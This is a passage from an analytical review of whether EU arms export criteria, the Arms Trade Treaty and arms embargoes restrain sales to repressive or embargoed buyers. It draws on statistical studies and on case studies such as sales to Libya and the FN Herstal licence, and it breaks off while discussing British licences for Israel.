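Erickson's longer series covers nine leading EU exporters from 1990 to 2010. Governments with bad human rights scores consistently received more major weapons than those with the best scores, while the amount that governments with very bad scores received did not differ significantly from the amount the best received. Soldiers and police use small arms in repression more often than major weapons. For a short period in the early 2000s, governments with the best scores received small arms more often than those with the worst, but by the end of the decade the order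 had reversed. Most of the small-arms differences are not statistically significant, so the brief improvement after the Code may be due to chance.

Other research on small arms found less evidence that the Code had an effect. In 2006 EU members refused 167 licence applications because of the risk of diversion, more than under any other criterion, and 120 of them concerned small arms. Yet the two studies of small-arms exports that Bromley cites found no discernible fall in transfers to destinations of concern. Governments might have refused the same applications without the Code, or the buyers may have turned to another EU supplier.

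The Code had a clearer effect on what governments disclosed. In January 1998, 4 of the 15 EU members had published a national report on their arms exports; by March 2008, 19 of 27 had. The number of governments that supplied every figure requested for the joint EU report rose from 5 of 25 to 15 of 25 in three years. A code without penalties might work this way if public exposure makes ministers hesitate. Some countries would probably have published more anyway, because their parliaments were pressing for it.

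Critics doubted that publicity changed decisions. Bromley quotes the scholar Neil Cooper, who called the Code "a form of weak regulatory tokenism" that gave all but the most dubious sales a veneer of legitimacy. Defence companies complained instead that they lost orders because other governments interpreted the criteria more loosely than their own. Their complaint would be consistent with the lack of harmonisation, but they have an obvious interest in making it.

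### Exports to "not free" countries

Simple percentages cover a longer period than most of the regressions. Chiara Bonaiuti, an arms control researcher, combined SIPRI's delivery data with the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. The table gives her figures from Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights* (2023) and adds the change between the two periods. She says the first three countries have a tradition of stricter export laws and the other two are more favourable to exports.

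| Exporter | Share going to "not free" countries, 1990–2000 | Share, 2010–2020 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6% | 26.2% | 23.6 |
| Italy | 3.1% | 36.4% | 33.3 |
| Sweden | 4.0% | 34.5% | 30.5 |
| France | 28.8% | 50.0% | 21.2 |
| Britain | 26.9% | 57.3% | 30.4 |

Bonaiuti thinks the figures suggest that strict rules can work. Countries with stricter laws sent a smaller share to "not free" buyers in both periods. She also compared the EU with the world from 2004 to 2021, and the EU share was lower throughout. The world figure includes the EU's own exports, which were about a third of the total in the mid-2000s, so the gap between the EU and everyone else was then about 1.5 times the gap she plots.

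The same numbers also support the view that the rules failed. Every share rose steeply over the period in which the EU adopted the Code and then made it binding. Germany's share grew tenfold and Italy's nearly twelvefold. On a simple average, the strict countries were 25 points below France and Britain in the 1990s and 21 points below them in the 2010s. That gap should have widened if strict laws had a growing effect.

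Neither reading accounts for what governments would have sold without the rules. Strict laws may be easier to pass in countries that do little business with authoritarian governments, and European exporters have many rich democracies nearby that buy weapons. Both would produce a low share even if licensing offices never refused a sale. The shares might also have risen faster without the rules. Bonaiuti puts part of the blame on the growing influence of commercial concerns over export policy, and says that governments make too little use of strict rules.

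By her account, the number of "not free" countries has also risen since 2006, and conflicts involving rich but repressive states have increased demand. If a customer that takes a fifth of a country's exports is reclassified from "partly free" to "not free", the share of exports going to "not free" countries rises by 20 points even if the exporter signs no new contracts. A government that keeps supplying such a customer may still be breaking its promise, because the criteria apply to each new licence, but that is a different failure from seeking out repressive buyers.

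Comparing the EU's share with the world's removes some of this problem, because reclassifying a customer raises both figures. It removes all of it only if the EU and other exporters send the same share of their arms exports to the countries whose ratings fell. A better calculation would keep each country's 1990s rating throughout and measure how much of the rise remained. The remaining rise would reflect changes in who bought weapons and how much, but the calculation would miss deliberate restraint towards governments that had become more repressive.

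### Whether legal force made a difference

The EU's Common Position on arms exports, adopted in December 2008, left the final decision to each government, and export bans never became automatic. Agence Europe's *EU adopts common rules on arms exports and military equipment* (2008), published three days after the adoption, had predicted "automatic export bans" on countries at war and countries that violate human rights.

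Bromley had been sceptical before the change. He noted that governments would have a legal duty to apply the criteria but that the substance of their obligations would stay the same. He thought the new status might lead more of them to write the criteria into national law. A SIPRI summary from the same period argued that the pressures on licensing decisions lay largely outside the Code and that changing its legal form was unlikely to affect them. It also reported that officials would not acknowledge that the Code was making their exports more restrictive.

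Statistical studies show no sign that legal force reduced sales to repressive buyers after 2008, but the evidence is weak. Blanton's data end in 2002, Perkins and Neumayer's in 2004, and Johnson and Willardson's in 2009. Erickson's run to 2010, by which time small arms were again going more often to governments with poor records. The two German studies run to 2013 and report poor compliance, but they pool the years before and after 2008. Bonaiuti's comparison of the EU with the world uses seven-year moving averages, which would spread any sudden change in 2008 over several years.

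The change is also hard to date precisely. Officials had agreed a final draft of the new rules by 2005, but France delayed its adoption because it wanted the EU to lift its arms embargo on China first. Governments could have followed the stricter text three years before it was adopted, and no court enforced it afterwards. EU members' sales to Libya between 2005 and 2010, a period that spans the change, broke several criteria, according to *Normative power and organized hypocrisy*.

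A better test would compare EU members with similar exporters outside the EU over several years before and after 2008, and would count new customers separately from old ones. If the previous section's account of reputation is right, there should be little change. The Common Position required more governments to publish reports, which might make exposure more likely, but most already published them by then.

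### The Arms Trade Treaty's first decade

Almost all the studies above use data that end before the Arms Trade Treaty came into force in December 2014, so they cannot show whether it changed sales. Research on the treaty has mainly covered which states joined, what they reported and what they wrote into national law.

The United States, the largest arms exporter, stayed outside the treaty. Barack Obama signed it, but a majority of senators opposed it, and Donald Trump later withdrew the signature, complaining that the treaty "fails to truly address the problem of irresponsible arms transfers". The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, wants Washington to stay out to keep full control over its exports, and argues that China exploits the treaty.

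That objection assumes the treaty would constrain the United States. According to Johnson and Willardson, Erickson found that the treaty's provisions would not have affected existing American policy and that the Obama administration supported it largely for diplomatic standing. The selection problem therefore applies here too.

Reporting is only a partial check on the treaty's members. A party may report either the exports it authorised or the exports that took place, so two countries' figures may measure different things, and some governments keep their reports private. The Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025) treats the reports as a useful measure of how states understand their obligations. But a delegate's account for the Stimson Center of the preparatory meeting for the treaty's tenth conference describes slides showing a decline in reporting and "minimal discussion of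 actual arms transfers", which leaves little room for peer pressure over the sales.

Laws have changed more visibly. Four years after the treaty came into force, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy found that parties generally had national laws or policies to carry out the prohibitions in Article 6, but applied the risk assessment in Article 7 in many different ways. The paper deliberately left out which transfers governments then approved, so it cannot show whether the new laws stopped any.

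One scholar reviewed the treaty's first decade in an article carried by the Indian news site Udayavani and concluded that exports still follow demand unless a sale carries "a huge expected political cost". Erickson similarly holds that governments give up only the sales most likely to cause a scandal.

The treaty's effect would be hard to measure even with good data. Many parties export no major weapons, and EU members were already bound by very similar criteria when they joined the treaty. A test would therefore have to rely on the few substantial exporters that took on new commitments by joining, such as China, and would cover too few years to separate the treaty's influence from that of wars and changes in demand.

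## Arms embargoes

The EU criteria and the Arms Trade Treaty leave officials to judge whether a risk is "clear" or "overriding". An embargo leaves them much less to judge, because it names the target and bans arms sales to it. If governments break their promises because the wording is loose, they should comply with embargoes much better than with the criteria.

Embargoes differ in legal force. In *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman (2007) distinguish two kinds of UN Security Council embargo. A voluntary embargo only calls on states to stop supplying a target, and most observers regard it as symbolic. A mandatory embargo legally binds every UN member. The Council imposed two mandatory embargoes between 1945 and 1989, on Rhodesia and South Africa, and 27 between 1990 and 2006. The EU imposes embargoes that apply to its members, and a single government can declare one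 for its own exporters.

Governments that break even mandatory embargoes seldom face formal penalties. In 2001 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Liberia for arming groups in Sierra Leone that were under embargo, and Fruchart and colleagues treat this as a precedent for punishing states that break the rules. Because such penalties are rare, embargoes test whether precise rules restrain suppliers without them. But UN embargoes are also legally binding and apply to rival suppliers, so any restraint may not be due to precision alone.

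### Lawful sales to embargoed buyers

Most research on embargoes used to start from known violations, so it gave little evidence of how often suppliers comply. In *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, Erickson (2013) also looked at ordinary trade, compiling yearly transfers from 22 leading suppliers to 189 possible buyers between 1981 and 2004. She marked the years in which the buyer was under an embargo by the UN, the EU, another organisation or the supplier's own government. About 8 per cent of the observations were under embargo. She counted only full calendar years of embargo, because annual data cannot separate a lawful delivery in March from an unlawful one in October if the embargo began in June.

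For major weapons, Erickson used SIPRI's estimates of volume. The records on small arms were too patchy for that, so she recorded only whether any transfer took place. Suppliers sent small arms in 33 per cent of the observations without an embargo and 20 per cent of those under a partial embargo, which covers only some weapons or some groups in the country. Differences between embargoed countries and others may explain part of this gap. After controlling for the buyer's wealth, oil production, level of democracy and alliances, she estimated that an embargo lowers the chance of a small-arms transfer by 6.4 percentage points, or about a fifth of the 33 per cent.

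Embargoes also reduced deliveries of major weapons. Full embargoes did so throughout the period, though slightly less after 2001. They had no reliable effect on small arms until 1995, around the time governments began to pay attention to that trade. Compared with unilateral embargoes, multilateral ones had a larger effect on small arms and a smaller effect on major weapons.

These data cover government-authorised sales that left a public trace. A government that breaks an embargo has a reason to hide the sale, so some of the measured fall may be in reporting rather than in sales. Individual cases support Erickson's conclusion that compliance is the norm, with exceptions. Moore (2010), whose work she cites, found no lawful transfers of major weapons to Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Iraq, Liberia, Rwanda or Sierra Leone while they were under UN embargoes, but he found that Russia and Britain had supplied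 missiles and combat aircraft engines to embargoed forces in Yugoslavia.

In *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2021) used customs records to measure the value of the small-arms trade between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017. They compared each pair's trade under an embargo with the same pair's trade in other years, so a buyer that always bought little would not by itself make embargoes appear to reduce trade. The margins of error below are approximate and derived from their published coefficients.

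| Situation of the buyer | Estimated change in the value of its small-arms imports | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Under any multilateral embargo | −33% | −47% to −15% |
| Under an EU embargo | −37% | −51% to −19% |
| Under a UN embargo | −21% | −44% to +10% |
| For each neighbour under an embargo | 0% | −6% to +7% |

Baronchelli and colleagues describe UN embargoes as ineffective, and suggest that a small group of similar countries finds it easier to enforce a ban than the whole UN does. Their figures don't rule out a substantial UN effect, though, since the central estimate is a fall of about a fifth. The estimated falls also depend on the quality of the data, and shrank by about 10 percentage points when the researchers dropped customs records that might include other military equipment.

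Their data contain an entry only where customs recorded some trade. If a supplier stopped selling to a country altogether, that pair has no entry for the year, so the calculation misses the strictest kind of compliance. Erickson's small-arms result fills part of this gap because it concerns the gatekeeping stage.

Both datasets end before 2018. Conditions have worsened since then. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes the international instruments as under significant strain in 2025, with states increasingly acting alone.

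### One exporter under precise and vague rules

Schulze and colleagues found that Germany fully complied with multilateral embargoes after 1990 but frequently breached vaguer standards. This allows a comparison within a single exporter, since the same government applied both sets of rules and faced the same arms industry. Ministers can hardly deny a breach if the buyer's name is on a list. Precision was not the only difference, however, because multilateral embargoes also bind rival suppliers, which reduces the danger of undercutting.

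Germany's record suggests that a precise embargo is not enough to secure compliance. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, report that UN embargoes did not make German sales to the targets any less likely during the Cold War. The embargo on South Africa, mandatory from 1977, named its target as clearly as later embargoes did.

Kranz (2016), in *Armed with Good Intentions?*, used archives and interviews with policymakers to trace how Germany and Britain treated embargoes over fifty years, mainly those on South Africa and China. Both governments at first regarded embargoes as a nuisance and sometimes violated them, but later championed them. Kranz concludes that the norm behind embargoes grew stronger and gave governments more to lose by violating them. In the earlier inequality, a named ban raises the chance that outsiders can prove a breach, and a stronger norm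 raises what the exporter loses if they do. Germany's record fits the idea that a government needs both a named ban and a strong norm before it refuses a profitable sale.

Governments have also used vague wording in embargoes to keep trading. The EU's embargo on China does not define which weapons it covers, and Britain, France, Germany and Italy continued some defence-related sales that they considered lawful. Austria, Finland and Spain, among others, kept exporting sporting guns to China. Erickson suggests that a loosely worded embargo may be easier to agree on but harder to check.

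According to Vorrath's *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (2024), UN resolutions have become more explicit since the 2000s. The 1992 resolution on Somalia banned deliveries of weapons and military equipment, and the Council later extended the ban to financing, training and technical advice. The Council still seldom lists the banned goods, except in its measures against nuclear and missile programmes. Many embargoes now exempt the security forces of the recognised government, which makes it harder to tell a lawful delivery from a breach.

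### Rising imports next door

A supplier can comply with an embargo on one country and sell more weapons to the country next to it. If the neighbour passes the weapons on, the embargo mostly changes their route. Bove and Böhmelt tested for this using deliveries of major weapons from 1960 to 2018. They compared countries next to a war zone under a mandatory UN or EU embargo with countries next to a war zone without one. Since both groups were near a war, a general fear of fighting should have affected both.

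Neighbours of embargoed countries imported over 70 per cent more arms, with a margin of error from about 32 to 126 per cent. In a second test, Bove and Böhmelt followed individual exporters and found that the typical exporter sold less to the embargoed country and more to its neighbours. The rise in neighbours' imports was smaller where the neighbour had a higher international standing, and the researchers found signs of it only where relations with the embargoed country were not hostile. One would expect these patterns if some neighbours were passing weapons on.

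This design can detect an unusual rise in imports but cannot show where the weapons went. Bove and Böhmelt say they don't know what share crossed the border. Neighbours may buy more because an embargo signals that the region is becoming dangerous, or exporters may look for new customers to replace the embargoed state. Countries next to an embargoed state were no more likely to go to war with another state. This weakens the first explanation, but governments also arm for wars that don't happen.

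Baronchelli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small arms and didn't find it. Their estimate for each embargoed neighbour is close to zero, and even the upper end of its margin of error, a 7 per cent rise, is far below 70 per cent. They also found that trade in sporting guns, which many embargoes leave out, did not rise after an embargo.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Small arms are easier to move unnoticed than tanks or aircraft, so if diversion explained the rise in neighbours' imports, we would expect at least as clear a rise in small arms. It is therefore more plausible that some of the rise in major weapons came from nervous neighbours arming themselves. But Bove and Böhmelt report that their finding also holds for the number of small-arms deals, and customs data may miss weapons that a neighbour supplies from its existing stocks. In 2005, UN investigators accused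 Rwanda and Uganda of routinely breaking the embargo on armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which both governments denied.

### Illegal sales inferred from share prices

DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, looked for embargo violations in share prices rather than trade records. They reasoned that investors close to an arms company may know about illegal sales that customs officers never see. When a war in an embargoed country suddenly gets worse, demand for weapons rises and the embargo is likely to last longer. The share price of a company that obeys the embargo should then fall, because the company gains nothing from the extra demand and must wait longer to sell again, while the share price of a company that sells illegally should rise.

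"Detecting Illegal Arms Trade" (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2010) identified 18 sudden changes in the intensity of fighting between 1990 and 2005 in eight countries under UN embargo, Yugoslavia and seven in Africa. It then measured how the shares of 153 arms companies moved over three days around each event, compared with what the wider market would predict. The study had no direct measure of what a company risked by breaking an embargo, so it used corruption in the company's home country as a proxy, assuming that companies in more corrupt countries risked less.

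When fighting got worse in countries under embargo, shares in companies from less corrupt countries fell by about 0.4 per cent, and shares in companies from more corrupt countries rose by about 0.7 per cent. The direction matched the prediction in 14 of the 18 events for the first group and in 13 for the second. The groups did not differ in this way when fighting changed in countries without an embargo. This counts against the idea that companies in more corrupt countries simply make the kinds of weapons that these wars use up.

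DellaVigna and La Ferrara used the price changes to estimate that the median company in a more corrupt country made between $1.7 million and $2.2 million a year, in 1984 dollars, from illegal sales to one embargoed country. The range reflects different assumptions about how much a sudden escalation increases demand. The estimate also assumes that investors are well informed, and it does not distinguish direct sales from sales through an intermediary. It is an average for publicly listed companies and does not cover private dealers.

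The method is weaker at identifying individual companies. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found 23 cases in which a company's shares repeatedly moved in the suspicious direction during the same conflict. Fourteen involved companies in less corrupt countries, where most of the sample was based. UN investigators' reports, which mostly name brokers, mentioned none of the companies in the sample, so they cannot confirm or refute the cases. DellaVigna and La Ferrara withheld the companies' names and recommended the method only for choosing which companies to investigate.

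### Why campaigners found violations everywhere

Sprague (2006) reached a much bleaker conclusion than Erickson. *UN arms embargoes*, a briefing for the Control Arms campaign, reviewed the 13 UN embargoes in force over the preceding ten years and found that none had stopped the flow of weapons to its target. Investigators had implicated companies and individuals in at least 30 countries, but prosecutors had convicted only a handful. Many states had not made it a crime to break an embargo.

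Both conclusions can be true because they rest on different measures. Erickson counted sales that governments authorised, whereas Sprague counted any supply, including illicit supply by private dealers. Campaigners asked whether an embargo had stopped all weapons, which a single shipment is enough to disprove. Erickson and Baronchelli et al. estimated average changes in trade, which can be large even if some weapons get through every embargo.

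Suppose a government at war buys €50 million of arms a year from lawful suppliers and €10 million from illicit ones. After an embargo, lawful suppliers cut their sales by 90 per cent to €5 million, while illicit suppliers double theirs to €20 million. The government's total arms imports fall from €60 million to €25 million, although campaigners can still document €25 million of violations. Evidence on real embargoes suggests that they, too, reduce supply without ending it. Erickson cites an estimate by Michael Brzoska that UN, EU and US embargoes reduced their targets' total recorded arms imports by 39 per cent. Sprague also accepts that embargoes sometimes made weapons harder and more expensive to obtain.

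Fruchart and colleagues found that the weapons that reached targets in breach of embargoes during armed conflicts were mainly small arms and ammunition, for which records are poorest. They also concluded that several governments next to embargoed countries in Africa and the Middle East had ignored embargoes that conflicted with their regional interests. Some targets, such as Yugoslavia, did not need imports. Yugoslavia made its own weapons and had enough left over to supply other countries under embargo.

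Nobody has a complete measure of compliance. Only a minority of UN members report how they carry out embargoes, and Vorrath notes that they do so irregularly and without a common standard. The size of the illicit trade therefore remains uncertain, although estimates from neighbours' imports and share prices suggest that the trade exists.

### Whether embargoes fall on unimportant buyers

Governments may comply with embargoes because they impose them on customers they can do without. Erickson notes that poorer countries are more likely to become targets, and suppliers may be reluctant to embargo allies. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a UN embargo. Fruchart and colleagues identified 21 cases between 1990 and 2006 in which the Council or a permanent member publicly threatened an embargo. In 9 of them, at least one permanent member gave the target military support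 after the threat. Baronchelli and colleagues likewise suspected that powerful EU members might protect their best customers from embargoes.

Two statistical tests suggest that this explanation does not account for the whole effect. Erickson repeated her analysis using only the countries most likely to face an embargo, such as those at war or with poor human rights records, and again found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Baronchelli and colleagues gave more weight to trade with countries that resembled the targets in their political system, repression, conflicts and military spending. They estimated that small-arms imports fell by 29 per cent, close to their original estimate of 33 per cent. Neither test can adjust for factors the researchers did not measure, such as a foreign ministry's private judgement that a customer no longer matters.

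Share prices measure more directly what suppliers gave up. Companies in less corrupt countries lost value when an embargo looked likely to last longer, so investors apparently thought that lawful sellers were missing out on sales. DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate that the median company in this group made about $2.9 million a year in lawful profit from one of the embargoed countries when no embargo applied. That was less than 1 per cent of the company's $408 million value.

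Embargoes on valued customers are rarer, and the clearest example, Iraq, gives mixed evidence. By 1989 Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, among others, had broken their own bans on arming Iraq during its war with Iran. From 1991 to 2003 the major exporters stopped authorised sales to Iraq. They may have done so partly because the later embargo was multilateral and mandatory, but after the invasion of Kuwait they also had little wish to keep Iraq as a customer.

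## Case studies of licensing decisions

When a buyer is under embargo, the outcome of most applications is already decided. For other buyers, officials weigh each sale against criteria such as the EU's. Yearly export totals show little about how they do this, so researchers can learn more by following individual decisions through licensing reports, court judgments and interviews. These sources sometimes record who objected to a sale, on what grounds, and whether the objection stopped it.

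### How a refusal reaches other governments

Denial notification, the EU's procedure against undercutting, should have visible effects on individual decisions if it works. If Germany refuses to let a firm sell 500 rifles to a foreign police force, for example, it sends the other members a form, which Bromley reprints with the rest of the 1998 Code. The form lists the destination, the goods and their quantity, the consignee, the end user if different, the reason for the refusal and the date. The other members may not use the notice for commercial advantage, even though it identifies a customer looking for a supplier.

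If an Italian firm applies to supply the same police force within three years, Italian officials must judge whether the sale is similar enough that they have to consult Germany, which has no veto. The Code itself does not define "essentially identical", so they might decide that 300 rifles of another model need no consultation. Germany would probably never find out, because members share the details of each refusal but exchange only financial totals for approvals, by destination and type of equipment. If an official talks a firm out of applying, other members are not notified, because there was no refusal.

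### Libya after the embargoes

The UN lifted its arms embargo on Libya in 2003 and the EU followed in October 2004. Muammar Gaddafi had accepted responsibility for a series of terrorist attacks and announced that he was dismantling his programmes for weapons of mass destruction. European governments hoped that Libya was becoming a normal partner.

The EU criteria also cover a buyer's record, however, and Libya's was bad. The Political Terror Scale, a yearly rating of repression, placed Libya every year from 2000 to 2010 at a level where political imprisonment is extensive and political murder may be common. Gaddafi had been in conflict with almost all his neighbours. Around the turn of the century Libya had also sent arms to Liberia, then under embargo, and to rebels in Sierra Leone.

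EU members licensed about €1,130 million of military equipment for Libya between 2005 and 2010. The yearly value rose from €59 million in 2006 to €344 million in 2009, according to Bromley's *The review of the EU Common Position on arms exports* (2012). From 2006 to 2010, France approved €390 million, Italy €315 million and Britain €98 million. The leaders of all three countries visited Gaddafi with arms company representatives. France also negotiated to sell Libya 14 Rafale fighters and eight Tiger helicopters, but Libya never signed the contracts, so the lack of deliveries is no evidence of restraint.

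Governments did sometimes use the criteria to refuse. Members turned down 54 applications between 2006 and 2010, citing repression 31 times, diversion 19 times, and danger to themselves or their allies 13 times. Germany accounted for 20 of these refusals and licensed no small arms for Libya at all. In 2008 it refused contracts worth about €131 million. That was more than it approved for Libya that year, and about half of what all EU members together approved. (Bromley puts these refusals in 2009, but he cites the German government's report for 2008.)

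In its largest refusal, in late 2008, Britain would not let a British dealer, York Guns, broker the sale of 130,000 Kalashnikov rifles from Ukraine to Libya. Officials feared that Libya would pass the rifles to the government of Chad or to rebels in Sudan. The rifles would never have entered Britain, so the refusal removed a middleman but left Ukraine free to sell by another route. American diplomats reported at the time that Libya might look for other sellers.

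In several years, some EU members approved goods of a type that others had refused, as these figures from Bromley show.

| Year | Type of equipment | Value licensed by EU members | Largest approver | Refusals by EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bombs, rockets, missiles and explosive charges | €1.6 million | Britain (all of it) | 7 |
| 2007 | Ground vehicles and components | €10.2 million | Britain (€5.9 million) | 2 |
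| 2009 | Imaging or countermeasure equipment | €5.6 million | France (€5 million) | 3 |

The categories are too broad to prove that this was undercutting. Two licences in the same category may cover a temporary export for an arms fair and a permanent sale, or sales to the army and to the police. Only the members' confidential notices could show whether any approved sale was essentially identical to a refused one.

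The contrast is clearer for small arms, which Germany and Britain refused to export but Belgium, France and Italy supplied. In November 2009 the Italian firm Beretta shipped 11,200 pistols, rifles and shotguns, worth €8 million, to Gaddafi's General People's Committee for General Security. Italy classed them as non-military goods, so the local authority in Brescia issued the permit rather than the national government. A promise about military exports has little force if officials can class semi-automatic rifles as non-military.

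Britain's approval of armoured personnel carriers for the Libyan police shows how a careful official can still approve a sale that looks like a breach. The licensing office recorded its concern about Libya's human rights record, particularly a 2006 riot that the police had handled badly and in which civilians died. But it decided that a British company's training in crowd control had reduced the risk enough. Footage from February 2011 showed British-made riot control vehicles in use against protesters, though not killing or injuring anyone. A parliamentary committee later concluded that both the government of the day and its predecessor had misjudged the risk of repression in the region.

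In March 2008, Spain delivered to Libya 1,050 cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. An international convention banning them followed two months later, and Spain declared its own moratorium in June. The delivery therefore broke neither commitment, although the EU criteria already applied to the sale. Gaddafi's forces fired these munitions into residential areas of Misrata in April 2011, and Spain publicly expressed regret. An expected ban gives manufacturers a reason to sell their stock first. If researchers compared Spain's exports just before and just after the moratorium, such a rush would make the moratorium look more effective than it was.

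Officials did not need to foresee the war of 2011, because the test under the criteria was whether there was a clear risk of repression, and the evidence of repression had not changed in a decade. In 2004 EU officials discussed a "toolbox" for countries just released from an embargo, under which members would have told each other every three months what they had licensed, in what quantity and for whom. Campaigners asked for it to cover Libya, but the members never adopted it.

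After the shooting started in Libya, the EU imposed an embargo on 28 February 2011, and Britain revoked 62 licences in March. This fits Erickson's view that governments respond to scandal at home. But the danger to civilians had also increased greatly, and a government that cared only about that danger would have done the same.

### A region that licensed its own company

The most closely documented sale to Libya was by the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal. In May 2008 it signed a contract worth about €12 million to supply the 32nd Brigade, which Gaddafi's son Khamis commanded. The order included 367 assault rifles, 30 light machine guns, 22,000 rifle grenades, over a million cartridges and 2,000 anti-riot guns. Belgium's regions issue arms export licences, and the Walloon government was both the licensing authority and FN Herstal's only owner.

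In February 2009 the commission that advises the Walloon government on arms exports opposed most of FN Herstal's deal with Libya in a confidential report, citing human rights and the risk of diversion. Mampaey (2009), in *Arms sales to Libya would be an implicit support to repression*, made much the same case publicly on 2 June and criticised the company for signing a contract with no guarantee of a licence. He thought approval would put Belgium in a delicate position with its European partners and damage FN Herstal's decade-long effort to improve its image.

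The Walloon government issued the licence that month, under pressure from the company and the trade unions. In one account, a court cancelled the licence a month later, after the weapons had left. In Bromley's, the court blocked the licence first and the Walloon government then reissued it. Either way the weapons reached Libya, and in 2011 opponents of Gaddafi filmed themselves with an FN Herstal rifle that the brigade had held.

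The procedure worked up to the last step. The advisers applied the right criteria, reached a clear conclusion and gave it to the ministers. The ministers then had to choose between a promise to other governments and an order for their own factory, whose workers were asking them to approve the order. The earlier inequality makes the same comparison between profit and the cost of exposure, but here the profit and the blame went to the same ministers.

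A court ruling that comes after delivery can embarrass a government, but it cannot bring the rifles back. Belgian judges have nonetheless continued to review Walloon licences. Van Durme reports in *Le Conseil d'État annule les licences d'exportations d'armes wallonnes en Arabie saoudite* that Belgium's highest administrative court annulled several licences for Saudi Arabia, partly because the government had not examined human rights there carefully enough.

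### Three smaller exporters

Studies of sales that ended badly may make licensing look worse than it is. Bromley's 2008 study examined three middle-ranking exporters, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. He interviewed more than 20 officials, politicians, campaigners and industry representatives, and asked separately about each country's laws, licensing procedures and actual decisions.

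The Czech case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The Czech Republic signed up to the Code's principles in 1998 but did not receive other members' refusal notices until it joined the EU in 2004. In 1999 it agreed to sell tanks to Yemen, although Poland had stopped a similar shipment after finding that Yemen had passed earlier tanks on to Sudan. When critics objected to a sale of 20 light combat aircraft to Yemen in 2002, an official replied that there was no embargo on Yemen, without addressing the Code's eight criteria.

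The Czech government began to refuse more licence applications around the time of accession. It rejected an application to sell pistols to Colombia, which had bought Czech arms until 2002, and it blocked sales to Iraq and Namibia for fear of diversion. In 2006 it issued 36 refusals covering 15 countries. Part of the apparent increase may come from better records, since the first full Czech report on arms exports appeared only in late 2004 and details of refusals came in later editions.

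American pressure also explains some of the best-known Czech refusals. In 2004 the government blocked the sale of ten radars to China because Washington objected, and in 2006 it reportedly stopped a sale of training aircraft to Venezuela. The United States could prevent the Venezuelan sale because the aircraft contained American parts. Meanwhile, the Czech Republic supplied all of the EU's recorded military exports to Mali, Nigeria and Syria in 2005. Many such customers had bought Czechoslovak equipment during the Cold War, and Czech officials were unwilling to refuse them spare parts and repairs. This matches the earlier statistical finding that suppliers treat old customers differently from new ones.

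The Dutch case suggests that a common code may loosen the policy of a government that was already strict. The Netherlands stopped arms exports to India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998. Other European governments did not follow, and Dutch ministers cited this when they relaxed the ban and then lifted it in 2003. An official said that talks with EU partners had contributed to the change.

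Dutch policy on Egypt changed in a similar way. The government refused seven licences for Egypt between 1999 and 2003, but in 2004 it announced a sale of armoured personnel carriers to the country. It explained that five of the seven refusals had lapsed in an EU-wide review of old denials. The Netherlands had also tried to persuade other EU members to consider whether a buyer reported its weapons to a UN register. They declined to make this a criterion, and the Dutch stopped treating a failure to report as enough reason to refuse a licence.

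One Dutch official told Bromley that the Code had had no effect on how permissive Dutch policy was. Dutch arms companies complained that their government was stricter than others, but a study the government commissioned in 2005, based on interviews with industry representatives, found the Netherlands stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, with no significant loss of business. If the study was right, Dutch restraint cost the industry little, so its survival is weak evidence of what a code can do when refusing exports is expensive.

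Spanish officials gave the Code more credit. One described a "radical change" in how Spain treated applications to export small arms, though the officials thought the Code was only part of the reason for it. The same official said that Spain had never approved a sale essentially identical to one that another member had refused. All three of Spain's refusals in 2006 concerned small arms. But many Spanish small-arms makers had gone bankrupt in the 1990s, leaving one company that produced military models, so these refusals cost Spain little.

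The clearest effect in Spain was on the law. Campaigners and members of parliament cited practices in other EU countries as examples, and in 2007 Spain adopted an arms trade law that refers to the EU criteria and requires the government to publish an annual report. Such campaigns have tended to succeed when the government lacked a majority and needed the support of smaller parties.

Officials in all three countries insisted that the Code had not forced them to change what they exported or where. They valued it as a source of information and as an argument to use against other ministries and companies that wanted a licence. A diplomat who wants to stop a sale can point to another government's refusal. This affects decisions, but only when someone in the government already wants to refuse.

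### Why scandals are a poor guide to the average

Journalists and researchers usually hear about a sale because something went wrong, which distorts any count of failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's licensing office receives 1,000 applications involving risky buyers. It would refuse 100 without a code, and it refuses 150 with one. Of the 850 sales that go ahead, five end in scandal. All five look like proof that the code is worthless, although it stopped 50 sales. If it had stopped none, 900 sales would have gone ahead and about five would still have ended in scandal. Counting scandals therefore cannot show whether a code is useful.

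Interviews can be biased in the other direction, because officials want to appear principled. Refusal counts can also mislead, because a government that refuses many licences may simply receive more bad applications. Germany refused 20 licences for Libya partly because German firms applied for them.

A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The British and German refusals show that officials did not simply ignore the criteria, and the FN Herstal licence shows that a clear finding under those criteria did not bind a minister. Cases also show at what point a promise fails, which a regression cannot. In Brescia the promise played no part in the decision, in London officials judged the risk acceptable, and in Wallonia ministers overruled the people who had judged it unacceptable. More disclosure might help in Wallonia, but a wider definition of military goods would do more in Brescia.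 To estimate how common each kind of failure is, a researcher would need a random sample of licensing files, including refusals, but governments keep those files closed.

### Licences for Israel since 2023

The war in Gaza led to lawsuits that put licensing reasons on the public record while the exports continued. Britain's current criteria, published in 2021, resemble the EU's, and one of them bars a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods in a serious violation of international humanitarian law. British law requires ministers to "have regard" to this guidance.

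On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it judged that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law and that the clear-risk test was met. The suspension covered 30 licences, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. The government exempted parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft that eight countries build together. British-made parts go into a shared pool of spares, which supplies the partner countries and customers such as Israel.

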